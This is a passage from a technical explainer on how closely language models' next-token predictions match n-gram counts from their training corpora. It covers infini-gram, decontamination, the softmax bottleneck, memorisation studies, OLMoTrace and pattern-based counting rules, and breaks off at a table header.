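In the longest-match model, the effective n varies by context and is one plus the length of the longest ending of the context that occurs in the corpus. In the Pile's validation set, according to the documentation of Infini-gram's *Python Package*, "love natural language" never occurs, but "natural language" occurs 257 times. The model therefore predicts the token after "I love natural language" from the last two tokens, so the effective n is 3. "Processing" follows 76 of the 257 matches, so its probability is 0.30.

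An estimate is sparse if the same token followed every match, which gives that token a probability of 1. In the four-line corpus, "the tired dog slept on the" has an effective n of 5 and a single match, followed by "floor". Sparse estimates can also rest on many matches. Liu and colleagues found "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" 42 times in a trillion-token corpus, always followed by "Approach", the last word of a textbook's title. Both tokens get a probability of 1, but high confidence from a language model is much better justified for "Approach" than for "floor". A comparison should therefore record the number of matches as well as the effective n.

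### Why comparisons leave out Kneser–Ney smoothing

The standard way to improve n-gram predictions was Kneser–Ney smoothing, published in 1995. Like Katz backoff, it subtracts a little from each count and gives the freed probability to a prediction from a shorter context. The difference is in how it makes that prediction. "Angeles" is a common word in American newspapers, but it nearly always follows "Los", so it is a poor guess after any other word. Kneser–Ney smoothing therefore ignores how often a word occurs and counts how many different words come before it:

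P(w) = number of different words that precede w / number of different two-word sequences

This formula is for the shortest context. Longer ones work similarly, and the results are valid probability distributions.

Most comparisons with language models use simpler methods than Kneser–Ney smoothing, which requires counting how many different tokens precede a sequence. A suffix array sorts occurrences by what follows them, so a program would have to visit them one by one to get this count, and there may be millions. Smoothing also matters less with more data. In Google's experiments, the quality of stupid backoff approached that of Kneser–Ney smoothing as the corpus grew. Kneser–Ney probabilities are also no longer simple frequencies, which makes them awkward for testing whether a model reproduces the frequencies in its training text.

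Leaving out smoothing makes n-gram models look worse on contexts with few matches. A language model and a smoothed n-gram model both give some probability to "dog" after "on the", but the longest-match model gives it zero, which increases its measured distance from the language model. Part of the gap between counts and language models may therefore come from using a weak n-gram model.

### Removing test text from the index

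If a test document is also in the corpus, the longest-match model copies the next token from it. Liu and colleagues therefore decontaminated their corpora before testing on the Pile's evaluation sets. They removed every document in which at least 80% of the 13-token sequences also occurred in the evaluation text. This filter removed 0.6% of the Pile's training documents overall, but 5.3% of those from GitHub, where people often copy code.

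The 80% threshold doesn't catch a long document that quotes one page of the test text, because that page is a small part of the document. Xu and colleagues instead take strings of 50 characters from each test item and find what share of them occurs anywhere in the corpus. An item counts as "dirty" if that share is at least 80%, however long the documents that contain the strings. But no threshold can determine which overlaps are leaks, because an identical sentence may be, as Liu and colleagues point out, an ordinary quotation that would also turn up in real use.

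Decontamination creates a different problem when the aim is to explain a language model's predictions, because the model has still learned from the removed documents and may have memorized passages that the index no longer contains. It is better to keep the index complete and either discard the test passages that overlap with it or test on text written after the corpus was collected. Liu and colleagues did the latter in an additional test on new Wikipedia articles. A test on contexts from the training text needs no decontamination, because the model and the index are meant to share that text.

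### Errors and how they show

Using the wrong tokenizer usually makes common phrases look rare. Models represent tokens as numbers, and the same number can stand for different tokens in different vocabularies, so a query with another tokenizer's numbers searches for a meaningless sequence of tokens. The public service returns the tokens it searched for along with each count, which makes the mistake easy to spot.

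Test text that has leaked into the training corpus makes n-gram counts seem to predict better than they would on new text. When this happens, the effective n rises by one at every token over a long passage and nearly every prediction is correct, because the longest-match model is matching a copy of the passage in the corpus. Common quotations and legal boilerplate produce the same pattern, so the researcher has to look at the matching documents to tell whether the test text leaked.

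Omitting a stage of training from the index has the opposite effect. The model assigns high probability to a continuation that the index hardly contains, which looks just like generalisation beyond the counts. Nik Khah notes that the index of OLMo-mix omits a final stage that trained OLMo 2 on a separate collection. Infini-gram offers another index that covers this stage and the examples used to turn the model into an assistant. For the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it adds 35 billion tokens, which are less than 1% of the total but came last in training. The two indexes together still can't include the answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning, so the version from before that stage is easier to test.

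Exact matching also misses some copies of a passage, which makes the model appear to have learned more than the corpus contains. A curly quotation mark or a different line break can prevent a match, so Nik Khah treats every count as a minimum. Extending a passage word by word can reveal the problem. Of twelve passages from novels, most kept the same count up to 40 words, but a few dropped to a tenth or less after about 25 words, where the copies began to differ in formatting. One reached zero within ten words. A 140-word paragraph usually had no matches even though the corpus contained many copies of the book, so a count of zero doesn't prove that a passage was new to the model.

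The public service also estimates the next-token distribution from a sample of at most 1,000 occurrences when a context occurs more than 1,000 times, and it marks the result as approximate. Rare continuations tend to disappear from these estimates. In an example with the limit set to 10, the estimated probability of "processing" after "natural language" was 0.37 instead of 0.30. The local version of the software has no fixed upper limit.

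A count of zero can also mean that the search failed. When the public service can't process a query, it returns an error message and no count, which a program that doesn't check for errors may record as zero. If the context of a fixed-length n-gram is missing from the corpus, the service returns a probability of −1, which would distort any average that includes it. Nik Khah begins every batch of searches with "It is a truth universally acknowledged", the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*, and saves no results if the count is zero.

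## Testing the model on contexts the corpus contains

A model is easiest to compare with n-gram counts when the training text contains the exact context, because the comparison needs no backoff. The counts then give the empirical next-token distribution, which is the fraction of the context's occurrences followed by each token. In July 2026, Izzo published a comparison of these distributions with the predictions of Pythia models on almost 84,000 contexts from the Pile.

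### Why training pushes the model towards the counts

In the first section's example, the loss was lowest when the model's probabilities matched the counts. The same is true of every context at once if the model is unrestricted, meaning it can change its prediction for one context without affecting any other. The proof takes only a few lines, and *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) sets it out for whole corpora.

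Take one context. Let q(t) be the share of its occurrences that token t followed, and p(t) the probability the model gives t. The average loss over these occurrences is

−Σ q(t) ln p(t) = −Σ q(t) ln q(t) + KL(q‖p)

The first term on the right depends only on the corpus, so the model can reduce only the KL divergence. Since ln x is never greater than x − 1,

−KL(q‖p) = Σ q(t) ln(p(t)/q(t)) ≤ Σ (p(t) − q(t)) ≤ 0

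where the sums run over the tokens that followed the context at least once. The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. The loss on the whole corpus is an average of these losses, weighted by how often each context occurs. An unrestricted model can minimise each of them separately, so its best prediction is the empirical distribution for every context, even one that occurs only once.

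A transformer cannot set its prediction for each context independently, because it uses the same parameters for all contexts and has far fewer parameters than the corpus has contexts. Training also stops before the loss reaches its minimum. The proof therefore shows what training pushes a model towards, but only measurement can show how close the model gets. Izzo tested only contexts from the training text because predictions obtained by backoff are not connected to the loss in the way the proof describes.

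### Choosing the contexts

Picking positions in the training text at random would yield contexts that nearly all have only one continuation. The comparison would then mostly measure how much probability the model gives to the next token of a text it was trained on. Pythia processes text in windows of 2,048 tokens, so the context at most positions is hundreds of tokens long. Izzo estimates that strings of 20 or more tokens seldom recur, except in copied text, and at most 20 of the 2,048 contexts in a window, or about 1%, are shorter than that.

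Izzo instead grouped contexts by length and frequency and drew equal numbers from each group where possible. The groups covered nine lengths, from 1 to 64 tokens, and seven frequency bands, from fewer than ten occurrences to more than a million. Some groups were nearly empty. For example, only 14 contexts in the sample had 64 tokens and occurred at least a million times. The final sample had 83,963 contexts, 83% of which occurred ten times or more.

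For each context, Izzo computed the total variation distance between the counts and the predictions of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, at many points in training.

### How closely the predictions match

For about 20% of the sample, the distance was at most 0.0056. If a context has only one continuation, this means that the model gave that continuation a probability of at least 0.9944. In all but the smallest models, distances were most often close to 0. But every model also had a cluster of contexts with distances close to 1, which remained at the end of training.

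Agreement generally improved with training and with model size. The 12-billion-parameter model was an exception to this trend in average distance, but only because of single-token contexts. Izzo warns against reading much into such reversals. Pythia's developers report that the two largest models, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, started from incorrectly specified initial values, which may have made their training less effective.

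The 2.8-billion-parameter model doesn't have this problem. The table gives medians for the tenth of contexts where its predictions were closest to the counts, the tenth where they were furthest away, and the whole sample. Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability. It is 0 for complete certainty and 4.61 for an even choice among 100 tokens.

| Median | Closest tenth | Whole sample | Furthest tenth |
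|---|---|---|---|
| Context length in tokens | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| Occurrences in the corpus | 22,380 | 3,573 | 2 |
| Entropy of the counts | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Entropy of the model's prediction | 0.0008 | 2.64 | 4.61 |

The closest matches are mostly long, common strings with one possible continuation, such as templates and pieces of code. The markup `ref-type="supplementary-` occurs 6.4 million times, and the 12-billion-parameter model's distance from the counts is 0.00. In the tenth of contexts with the largest distances, the counts usually give one token a probability of 1, while the model spreads its probability over many. Large distances therefore tend to occur because the model is uncertain, and seldom because it is confident about a different token.

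For single-token contexts, moderate distances are the most common. As contexts grow to 4, 16 and 64 tokens, the distances move towards both extremes, so the model matches some long contexts almost perfectly and others hardly at all. Izzo suggests that short contexts contribute too little to the loss for the model to learn them exactly. Only 16 of the 2,048 predictions in a window, less than 1%, use 16 tokens of context or fewer.

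The models matched the counts almost exactly on 20% of a sample balanced by length and frequency, which Izzo designed to contain many repeated contexts. The 20% is therefore not the share of a language model's predictions that counts explain in general. No context in the sample is longer than 64 tokens, whereas 97% of the predictions in a full training window use more than that. The figure would also have been higher if the sample had included more boilerplate, and lower if it had included more rare phrases.

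### Counting only the starts of training windows

One possible reason for the remaining gap is that the counts include the wrong occurrences. Pythia's training text is one long sequence of tokens cut into windows, and the model predicts each token from everything before it in the same window. "On the" is the model's whole context only when a window begins with those words, so the distribution that minimises the loss for the input "on the" depends only on the occurrences at the start of a window.

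Izzo computed these restricted counts for a second sample of 56,052 contexts, and the models were further from them than from the ordinary counts. This is partly because the restricted counts are noisier. Each window takes up 2,049 tokens, including the last one to be predicted, so on average the restricted counts use only one occurrence in 2,049.

Izzo made two more sets of counts, from strings that began 1 token and 1,024 tokens into a window, to separate this noise from any effect of position. These sets used about as much data as the counts from the start of a window. The distances were almost the same for all three sets, across model sizes and throughout training. The models had learned to treat a string at the start of a window much like the same string elsewhere, although nothing in training required this.

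A mistake in the index could have produced the same result, so Izzo trained a model for 1,000 steps on just two batches of text. This model's predictions were much closer to the counts from window starts. Shifting the strings by one token clearly increased the distance, and shifting them by 1,024 brought the median distance close to the maximum. The method can therefore detect an effect of position when there is one. Izzo used the ordinary counts for all other tests.

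### The softmax bottleneck

Another possible cause is the last step of the network, which turns its result into probabilities. By this point the model has converted the context into a vector h of d numbers, and it has a vector w of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. It multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the products to get a score for the token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

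P(t | context) = exp(h · w(t)) / Σ exp(h · w(s))

where the sum runs over every token s in the vocabulary. If d is small, some combinations of predictions are impossible. Suppose d = 1, so that each vector is a single number, and the numbers for "floor", "sofa" and "dog" are 2, 1 and 0. A context with the number h gives them scores of 2h, h and 0. "Floor" has the highest score if h is positive and "dog" has it if h is negative, so no context can make "sofa" the most likely word.

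A larger d allows more combinations but still limits them. In a table of scores with one row per context and one column per token, every row must be a weighted sum of the same d rows, so the table's rank is at most d, a limit called the softmax bottleneck.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, argued that natural language needs a much higher rank than models of the time allowed, because predictions depend on context in many subtle ways. For example, "North" often comes before "Korea" in news about international politics, but rarely in a textbook on American domestic history. Language models then had a d in the hundreds and vocabularies of up to about 100,000 words. Averaging several softmax predictions removes the limit on rank, and a model that did so lowered the record perplexity on a standard test from 51.1 to 47.7. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024),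 in *Why do small language models underperform?*, blamed the bottleneck for a drop in performance late in the training of models with d below 1,000.

Izzo tested whether the bottleneck could explain the gap between Pythia and the counts. He dropped the rest of the network and gave each context in the sample its own vector of 2,560 numbers, the width of the 2.8-billion-parameter model. He then adjusted these vectors and the token vectors to fit the counts as closely as possible. The predictions were far closer to the counts than those of even the largest trained models. The output layer can therefore express these distributions, contrary to what Yang and colleagues expected.

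The main weakness of this test is that it covers only 83,963 contexts, whereas in training the same token vectors have to work for about 300 billion predictions. Those contexts occur 254 billion times in total, but they are a small number of distinct strings. Izzo leaves open whether such a good fit is possible for many more contexts.

The output layer could also make the counts harder to learn, even if it can express them. After each prediction, training computes an error for every token in the vocabulary. The output layer compresses these errors into d numbers before they reach the rest of the network. Godey and Artzi found that this compression removed 95–99% of the error signal, measured by its overall size, in five model families, including Pythia.

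They also trained a transformer on an artificial language in which each text repeats one symbol. The model can in principle predict this language perfectly, and it learned to do so when the vocabulary was small. With the largest vocabularies, none of the learning rates they tried worked properly. Izzo's test doesn't measure this kind of difficulty, so the output layer may still contribute to the gap.

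### Differences between training runs

Randomness in training may also contribute to the gap between a model's predictions and the counts, but it can't be the only cause for the two larger models in Izzo's comparison. Separate runs of these models were closer to each other, on average, than to the counts. If randomness were the only cause, the runs' predictions would average out to the counts, and two runs would be at least as far apart as each was from the counts. The runs must therefore deviate from the counts partly in the same way.

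The distances to the counts cluster near 0 and 1, whereas the distances between runs are mostly moderate, with a second cluster near 0 that grows during training. Izzo interprets this to mean that a given size of transformer learns a typical prediction for each context, and each run adds some noise to it. The typical prediction can be far from the counts.

The repeated runs come from van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), who in *PolyPythias* trained each of five sizes of Pythia nine more times, varying the initial parameters and the data order. The largest had 410 million parameters, so there is no such test for the models with billions. Randomness probably matters less for those models. Fehlauer and colleagues found that separate runs of larger models become more alike again late in training, while runs of the smallest models end up about as different from each other as they began. Randomness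 also matters less for some contexts than for others. Nguyen found that predictions that vary little between runs tend to be those that a counting rule describes well.

Smaller models are also less stable within a single run. For individual contexts, the 70-million-parameter model's distance from the counts repeatedly rose and fell during training, while the 12-billion-parameter model's changed more smoothly. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) offers an explanation. In a small model, training on common tasks overwrites what the model learned from a rare task before the next example of that task arrives. A larger model keeps some of what it learned and can build on it.

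### Contexts with only one or two occurrences

Much of the largest disagreement between the model and the counts comes from noise in the counts. In the tenth of the sample where the two are furthest apart, the median context occurs only twice in the corpus. If a phrase occurs once and 100 words are equally likely to follow it, a model that gives each word its correct probability will still be at a distance of 0.99 from the counts.

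The phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like", mentioned in the section on measures, seems to be such a case. The largest Pythia model's prediction is about as uncertain as an even choice among 470 tokens. Giving nearly all the probability to the word that follows the phrase in the corpus would have reduced the training loss, but it would predict almost any other text containing the phrase poorly. A prediction that differs from a single occurrence can therefore be a sign that the model has generalised well.

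The model also had little opportunity to memorise the phrase. Pythia models made slightly less than one pass through the Pile, or about one and a half passes for the versions trained on deduplicated text, according to the project's documentation (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms). In training, the phrase almost certainly followed earlier text from the same document, whereas Izzo's test gave the model the phrase alone.

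When a context occurs only once in the corpus, a model's agreement with the continuation found there is just as ambiguous. Some rare contexts, such as error messages from a program or items in a numbered list, have a continuation that is easy to guess from similar text. Izzo found that the models often gave such continuations a moderate or high probability. If a list has reached item 46, a model can predict "47" without having memorised that list. The distance is then small, but the model need not have used the counts for that exact context.

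### Frequent contexts with many continuations

The most surprising failures involve contexts that occur at least 10,000 times, too often for noise to explain them. In these contexts, the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions were further from the counts when the counts were more spread out. The rank correlation between entropy, which measures that spread, and distance was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both put the contexts in the same order.

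One example is the Java fragment `@Expose private String`, which precedes a variable name. It occurs 14,151 times in the corpus, and the distance is 0.79. The distribution of next tokens in the corpus is as uncertain as an even choice among about 310 tokens, while the model's prediction is as uncertain as an even choice among about 1,000. The model correctly gives probability to many names, but it spreads that probability too widely or over the wrong ones.

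With this many occurrences, the counts should be fairly reliable. If 1,000 tokens were equally likely and the context occurred 10,000 times, a perfect model would be about 0.125 from the counts on average, which is much less than 0.79. The model can also match the counts closely when the next token is uncertain. The markup `-type="table-fn` has more than one common continuation, and the model's distance from the counts there is only 0.01.

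*Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) describes a similar pattern in OLMo 2. The study used the 13-billion-parameter model's predictions as a substitute for the true probabilities and measured how well the 1-billion-parameter model matched them. Exact contexts rarely recur, so it estimated each context's frequency by counting other contexts that the larger model represented with similar vectors. Among equally frequent contexts, the smaller model did worse on those with a larger number of plausible continuations. Some of that difference could come from errors in the larger model's predictions, but the pattern also appeared in artificial data.

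Among frequent contexts with many continuations, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model tended to match the longer ones better, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between length and distance. Izzo suggests that a longer input lets a transformer compute a wider range of predictions, much as writing out intermediate steps helps a model with a difficult problem. Short fragments may also be harder to match because they are unusual inputs. In training, the model usually had preceding code that narrowed down the likely names after `@Expose private String`. Given only that fragment, it has to average over every program that contains it to match the counts.

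## Testing the longest match on new and generated text

The corpus rarely contains the whole context of a token in new text, so there are usually no exact counts to compare with a model's prediction. The longest-match model uses the longest ending of the context that the corpus contains. Liu and colleagues tested it in 2024, first on human-written text and then on the output of language models. The test on human-written text shows which tokens the counts can predict, but only the test on generated text compares the counts with a language model.

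### Predicting human-written text

The counts came from the Pile's training text, which had 360 billion tokens after decontamination. Liu and colleagues took 50 test documents from each domain of the Pile's validation set (patents, emails, program code and so on) and cut each one to 1,024 tokens. Each domain therefore had about the same weight in the results, regardless of its share of the corpus. They counted a prediction as correct if it gave the actual next token a probability above 0.5. This slightly understates how often the most likely token was right, because a token can be the most likely one even when its probability is below 0.5.

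The longest match was correct on 47% of tokens and a 5-gram model on 29%. The effective n had a median of 7 and a mean of 9.1, and it was at least 5 for over 90% of tokens. The 5-gram model's four tokens of context were therefore nearly always in the corpus, but the model did not use any earlier tokens that also matched. The threshold of 0.5 may also put the 5-gram model at a disadvantage, since shorter contexts tend to have more varied continuations.

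Accuracy rose with the length of the match and exceeded 75% when the effective n was at least 16. At an effective n of 16, the previous 15 tokens match a passage in the corpus, as happens in quotations and boilerplate, and the next token tends to match as well. The number of times the match occurred in the corpus made little difference to accuracy.

More than half of all tokens had a sparse estimate, in which every match had the same continuation. These estimates were correct 75% of the time, and over 80% when the effective n was at least 14. They must therefore account for at least 37 percentage points of the 47% overall accuracy. On the remaining tokens, where the matches had several continuations, the longest match was correct less than a fifth of the time.

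The longest match is good at completing words, names and common phrases that the text has already started. It predicts the later pieces of "hippopotamus", the "in" after "born", and the rest of "Trinity College" after "educated at Tr". It is poor at predicting the first token of a name, which often determines the fact the sentence states. Many names can follow "educated at", and the right one depends on who the sentence is about, which is often given further back than the match extends.

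### How new the test text was

The 47% may be too high for text that is really new. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) searched the Pile's full training text for passages from 500 validation documents, each cut to 1,000 tokens. A quarter of the documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training text, and 2.4% appeared there in full. Liu and colleagues' filter removes only training documents that consist mostly of test text, so many shorter overlaps probably remained.

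Match lengths also suggest that accuracy would be lower on new text. A mean effective n of 9.1 corresponds to an average match of 8.1 tokens. Merrill and colleagues found an average of only 4.7 tokens for Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete. Shorter matches would normally mean lower accuracy, but the two studies used different tokenizers and kinds of text, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

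### Predicting what a model generates

For the second test, Liu and colleagues gave language models the first 50 tokens of each document and let them continue to the document's original length. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks its most likely token, so each correct prediction from the counts matches the model's top choice.

Agreement was about as high as on human-written text. The counts therefore gave most of the probability to very roughly half of the models' top choices. But greedy output had longer matches in the corpus than human text did, so agreement might be lower if the models were predicting the next token of human documents.

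The test included three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text is not public, and GPT-J and three sizes of GPT-Neo, which were trained on the Pile. Agreement with the counts was higher for GPT-J and GPT-Neo. Liu and colleagues think this is probably because the counts came from these models' own training data. Model size can't explain the difference, because agreement rose slightly with size, and the largest Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters compared with GPT-J's 6 billion.

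Liu and colleagues also generated text by sampling. More randomness led to shorter matches and less agreement. Nucleus sampling came closest to human text in its distribution of match lengths. This method draws only from the most likely tokens, taking just enough of them to reach a set share of the total probability.

Agreement rises almost steadily with the length of the match on human-written and sampled text, but on greedy text it swings up and down, especially for smaller models. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it drops sharply at an effective n of 20, 24, 28 and 32. Liu and colleagues suspect that the way transformers encode token positions causes this pattern, but they didn't test it. They put the odds of such a pattern arising by chance at less than 1 in 10^99. However, their test treats tokens as independent, even though neighbouring tokens in a long match belong to the same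 passage, so a few repeated passages could have a large effect on the result.

### Combining the counts with a neural model

The counts and the language models also fail on different tokens. Liu and colleagues grouped the tokens of the human-written documents by the probability that Llama 2 gave them. The longest match did best on tokens to which Llama 2 gave high probability. But even on tokens to which Llama 2 gave almost no probability, the longest match was correct more than 20% of the time, and 50% of the time when its estimate was sparse.

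Mixing the two predictions makes use of this difference:

P(token) = λ P(token from counts) + (1 − λ) P(token from the neural model)

Suppose λ is 0.2 and the neural model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, while the counts give it 1. The mixture gives it 0.208, and the penalty falls from 4.61 to 1.57. If the counts are wrong and give the correct token 0, while the neural model gives it 0.5, the mixture gives it 0.4, and the penalty rises only from 0.69 to 0.92. The counts can therefore be wrong fairly often and still reduce the average loss. Liu and colleagues used validation text to choose one λ for sparse estimates and another for the rest.

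They report the improvement as a share of the distance to a perplexity of 1, which would mean perfect prediction. The table gives some of their results on test text. GPT-2 and GPT-J share a tokenizer, so their perplexities are comparable with each other, but not with those of Llama 2 or SILO, which each use a different tokenizer. SILO's figure also covers only emails.

| Neural model | Source of the counts | Perplexity alone | With counts | Improvement |
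|---|---|---|---|---|
| SILO, 1.3 billion parameters | Pile | 15.71 | 4.85 | 73% |
| GPT-2, 1.6 billion | Pile | 14.61 | 9.93 | 34% |
| GPT-J, 6.7 billion | Pile | 6.51 | 5.85 | 12% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Pile | 4.65 | 4.20 | 12% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | Pile and RedPajama | 4.65 | 3.95 | 19% |

The often-quoted 73% is an extreme case. SILO's developers trained it only on permissively licensed text, mostly code and government documents, and the test was on emails from the energy company Enron. The Pile's training text contains other Enron emails, so the counts gave SILO access to a kind of text that was rare in its own training data. In further experiments with Llama 2, almost all of the improvement came from the part of the corpus in the same domain as the test.

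GPT-J's 12% is more relevant to how well counts explain a model's predictions, because GPT-J had already been trained on the Pile. It either didn't learn or didn't use information in its training text that would have improved its predictions. Some of the improvement may still come from passages that the test documents share with the corpus. To rule this out, Liu and colleagues used Wikipedia articles from April to August 2023, which are newer than both corpora. The same kind of mixture improved the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 by 0% to 6%, depending on the month. When a second model set λ for each token from the length and frequency of its matches, the improvement was 3% to 20%.

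The mixture had lower perplexity but did not generate better text. In preliminary experiments, the counts occasionally led it to generate an irrelevant token, and the text after that went off topic. Such a mistake matters little when the mixture only scores existing text, because it predicts the next token from the actual text.

### How much generated text repeats the corpus

To test how much of a model's output already exists in its training text, Merrill and colleagues measured n-gram novelty, the share of n-token sequences in a text that never occur in the training corpus. They had Pythia models write 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each without a prompt, and compared these with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile was complete.

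For the 12-billion-parameter model, 93% of 10-token sequences were new, compared with 98% in the human text. Short sequences were new slightly more often in the model's text than in the human text, at 8% compared with 5% for two-token sequences. Many of the long repeats were boilerplate, such as a 64-token stretch of the Apache software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile.

Merrill and colleagues contrast their result for Pythia with a 2021 study by McCoy and colleagues, which introduced a tool called RAVEN and tested small models trained on at most 40 gigabytes of text. Those models showed the reverse pattern, with short sequences less novel than those in human text and long ones more novel. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the size of the models and corpora may explain the difference. The comparison also depends on which human text is used. McCoy and colleagues used validation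 text, and when Merrill and colleagues did the same, Pythia's output appeared more novel than human writing at every length, because so much of the Pile's validation text also occurs in the training text.

The average match with the training text grew from 4.2 tokens for the smallest Pythia model to 6.2 for the largest, compared with 4.7 for the new human text. The decoding method had a stronger effect than model size. At a temperature of 0.5, which favours likely tokens, only 71% of the largest model's 10-token sequences were new. With beam search, which looks for a continuation that is likely as a whole, the model reproduced 408 consecutive tokens of its training text.

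Text generated with nucleus sampling also had long matches, averaging 8.9 and 9.7 tokens at two common settings. Liu and colleagues found that nucleus sampling resembles human text, but they compared it with validation text, whose matches averaged 8.1 tokens. Nucleus sampling may therefore be closer to human text that partly repeats the corpus than to new writing.

Results also depend on which corpus the researchers search. In *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024) searched RedPajama for matches and combined the share of unmatched words at different lengths into a "Creativity Index". Professional writers and historical figures scored 66% higher than language models on average. Training models on human feedback lowered their scores by 30%.

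In *Beyond Memorization*, Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared OLMo-7B with its assistant version and found that such training had the opposite effect. The assistant's output contained more new sequences in all three tasks. In lines of poetry, the share of new 5-token sequences rose from 41% to 71%. They suggest that the results differ because they searched the models' own training data, while Lu and colleagues searched general web text. But Padmakumar and colleagues tested only one pair of models, so the effect may not be general.

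### Tracing a response to its training text

OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) lets anyone look up such matches for a single response. It uses infini-gram to search the training text of the OLMo models, which is public. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, it searches all 4.6 trillion training tokens, including the examples used to turn the model into an assistant.

The tool first finds every stretch of the response that occurs word for word in the training text and would stop matching if it were any longer. Each stretch must stay within one sentence and contain only whole words. The tool then multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the smallest products, one for every 20 tokens of the response. These stretches are usually long or contain rare words. The tool retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch it keeps and ranks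 the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response of 458 tokens.

In one example, OLMo solved a math competition problem, and OLMoTrace found one step of its calculation, the number of ways to choose 4 items from 10, in the training text. The match shows that the model could have learned this step from that text, but not how it solved the problem. OLMoTrace's developers warn against treating the documents it finds as causes of the response. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of language models, adds that matches can't explain how a model combined several sources, as it may do in a translation or a poem. The highlighted share of a response also doesn't measure how much of it repeats the corpus, because the tool is designed to show only the most distinctive matches.

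Exact matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match in two, and the remaining pieces are so short that many unrelated programs contain them. For fragments longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a competing method.

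### Why a match does not show copying

If a model writes "the dog slept on the floor" and its training text contains that sentence, the model may have memorised it. But the model could also have written it without having seen it, because each word is likely to follow the ones before. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how often a model's output matches, word for word, text that it can't have memorised.

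In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured this with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training text and another 5,000 from entries dated after its training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding reproduced the next 10 exactly. It did so for 7.5% of the training passages and 1.8% of the new ones. Good prediction alone therefore accounts for about a quarter of the apparent memorisation.

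With 50 tokens to reproduce, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the only match among the new passages was actually in the training data. A match of this length is therefore much better evidence of memorisation, but it still doesn't show which document the model learned from when there are thousands of copies, as with the Apache licence.

The absence of a match is ambiguous too. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) found 50-token sequences that a model could complete when given the first half. They deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the training text and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the sequences. Some of those it completed were predictable patterns, such as counting, and others remained in the training text as near-copies or shorter fragments. When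 the researchers also deleted text that partly overlapped with the sequences, the share fell to about 1%.

They concluded that n-gram overlap is a poor test of whether a text was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues object to a further conclusion, that reproducing a text is unreliable evidence of memorising it. They argue that a model trained on a near-copy has in effect seen the text, so the text shouldn't be counted as unseen.

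## Fitting counting rules to each prediction

The longest-match model uses every token of its match, even if some of those tokens hardly affect what comes next. Nguyen's more flexible method has several hundred counting rules that each use the last few tokens differently. For each prediction of a language model, Nguyen kept the rule whose prediction was closest to the model's.

### Patterns with gaps and wildcards

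A rule, in this method, gives each of the last few tokens one of three symbols. A plus keeps the token. A minus drops it and closes the gap. An asterisk replaces it with a wildcard, which matches any single token. The result is a pattern, and the rule predicts from the places in the training text where that pattern occurs:

P(next token | pattern) = C(pattern, then next token) / C(pattern, then any token)

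If every symbol is a plus, this is an ordinary n-gram prediction.

The four-line corpus from the first section shows what the other symbols add. Given "the tired dog slept on the", the rule `+-++++` drops only "tired", which backoff could not do, and predicts "floor" from the second line. The rule `+-*+++` also replaces "dog" with a wildcard. Its pattern, `the * slept on the`, matches the first two lines, so "sofa" and "floor" each get a probability of 1/2.

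Dropping a token is different from replacing it with a wildcard. Dropping "tired" from "the tired dog" leaves "the dog", which matches only where the two words are next to each other in the corpus. Replacing "tired" with a wildcard gives `the * dog`, which matches "the old dog" and "the brown dog" but not "the dog".

Nguyen modelled the three symbols loosely on attention. A plus stands for a token that receives attention and a minus for one that receives none. An asterisk stands for a token whose identity doesn't matter, as when "tired" could also be "brown" or "furry". Attention gives tokens graded weights, though, whereas a rule either requires an exact match for a token or doesn't.

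### The suffix, subgram and full rulesets

Nguyen grouped the rules into three sets, each with a limit M on how many tokens back a rule can reach:

- The suffix ruleset allows only pluses. It contains the ordinary n-gram predictions from the last token, the last two tokens and so on up to M.
- The subgram ruleset allows pluses and minuses. Its rules can use any selection of the last M tokens, in their original order.
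- The full ruleset also allows wildcards.

All three include a rule that ignores the context and predicts from the overall frequency of each token.

With M = 7, the suffix ruleset has 8 rules and the subgram ruleset has 128. Nguyen gives 378 distinct rules for the full ruleset, but the correct number appears to be 610. The paper's counts for M = 1 to 6 are 2, 5, 13, 34, 89 and 233. From 13 onwards, each count is three times the previous one minus the one before that, so the next should be 3 × 233 − 89 = 610. Counting the patterns directly gives the same total, since 377 reach back exactly seven tokens and 233 are shorter. Nguyen probably got 378 by adding only the rule that ignores the context to the 377, instead of all 233 shorter ones. The mistake doesn't seem to affect the experiments, because the paper's examples include best-fitting rules that use only the last two tokens, and a set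 of 378 built this way would not contain them.

### Choosing the closest rule

Suppose the training text contains "the tired dog slept" once, "the old dog slept" once and "the brown dog barked" twice. Given "the tired dog", the language model predicts "slept" with probability 0.6 and "barked" with probability 0.4. The table compares this prediction with the predictions of some of the rules.

| Symbols | Pattern | Matches | Prediction | Total variation distance | Top-1 agreement |
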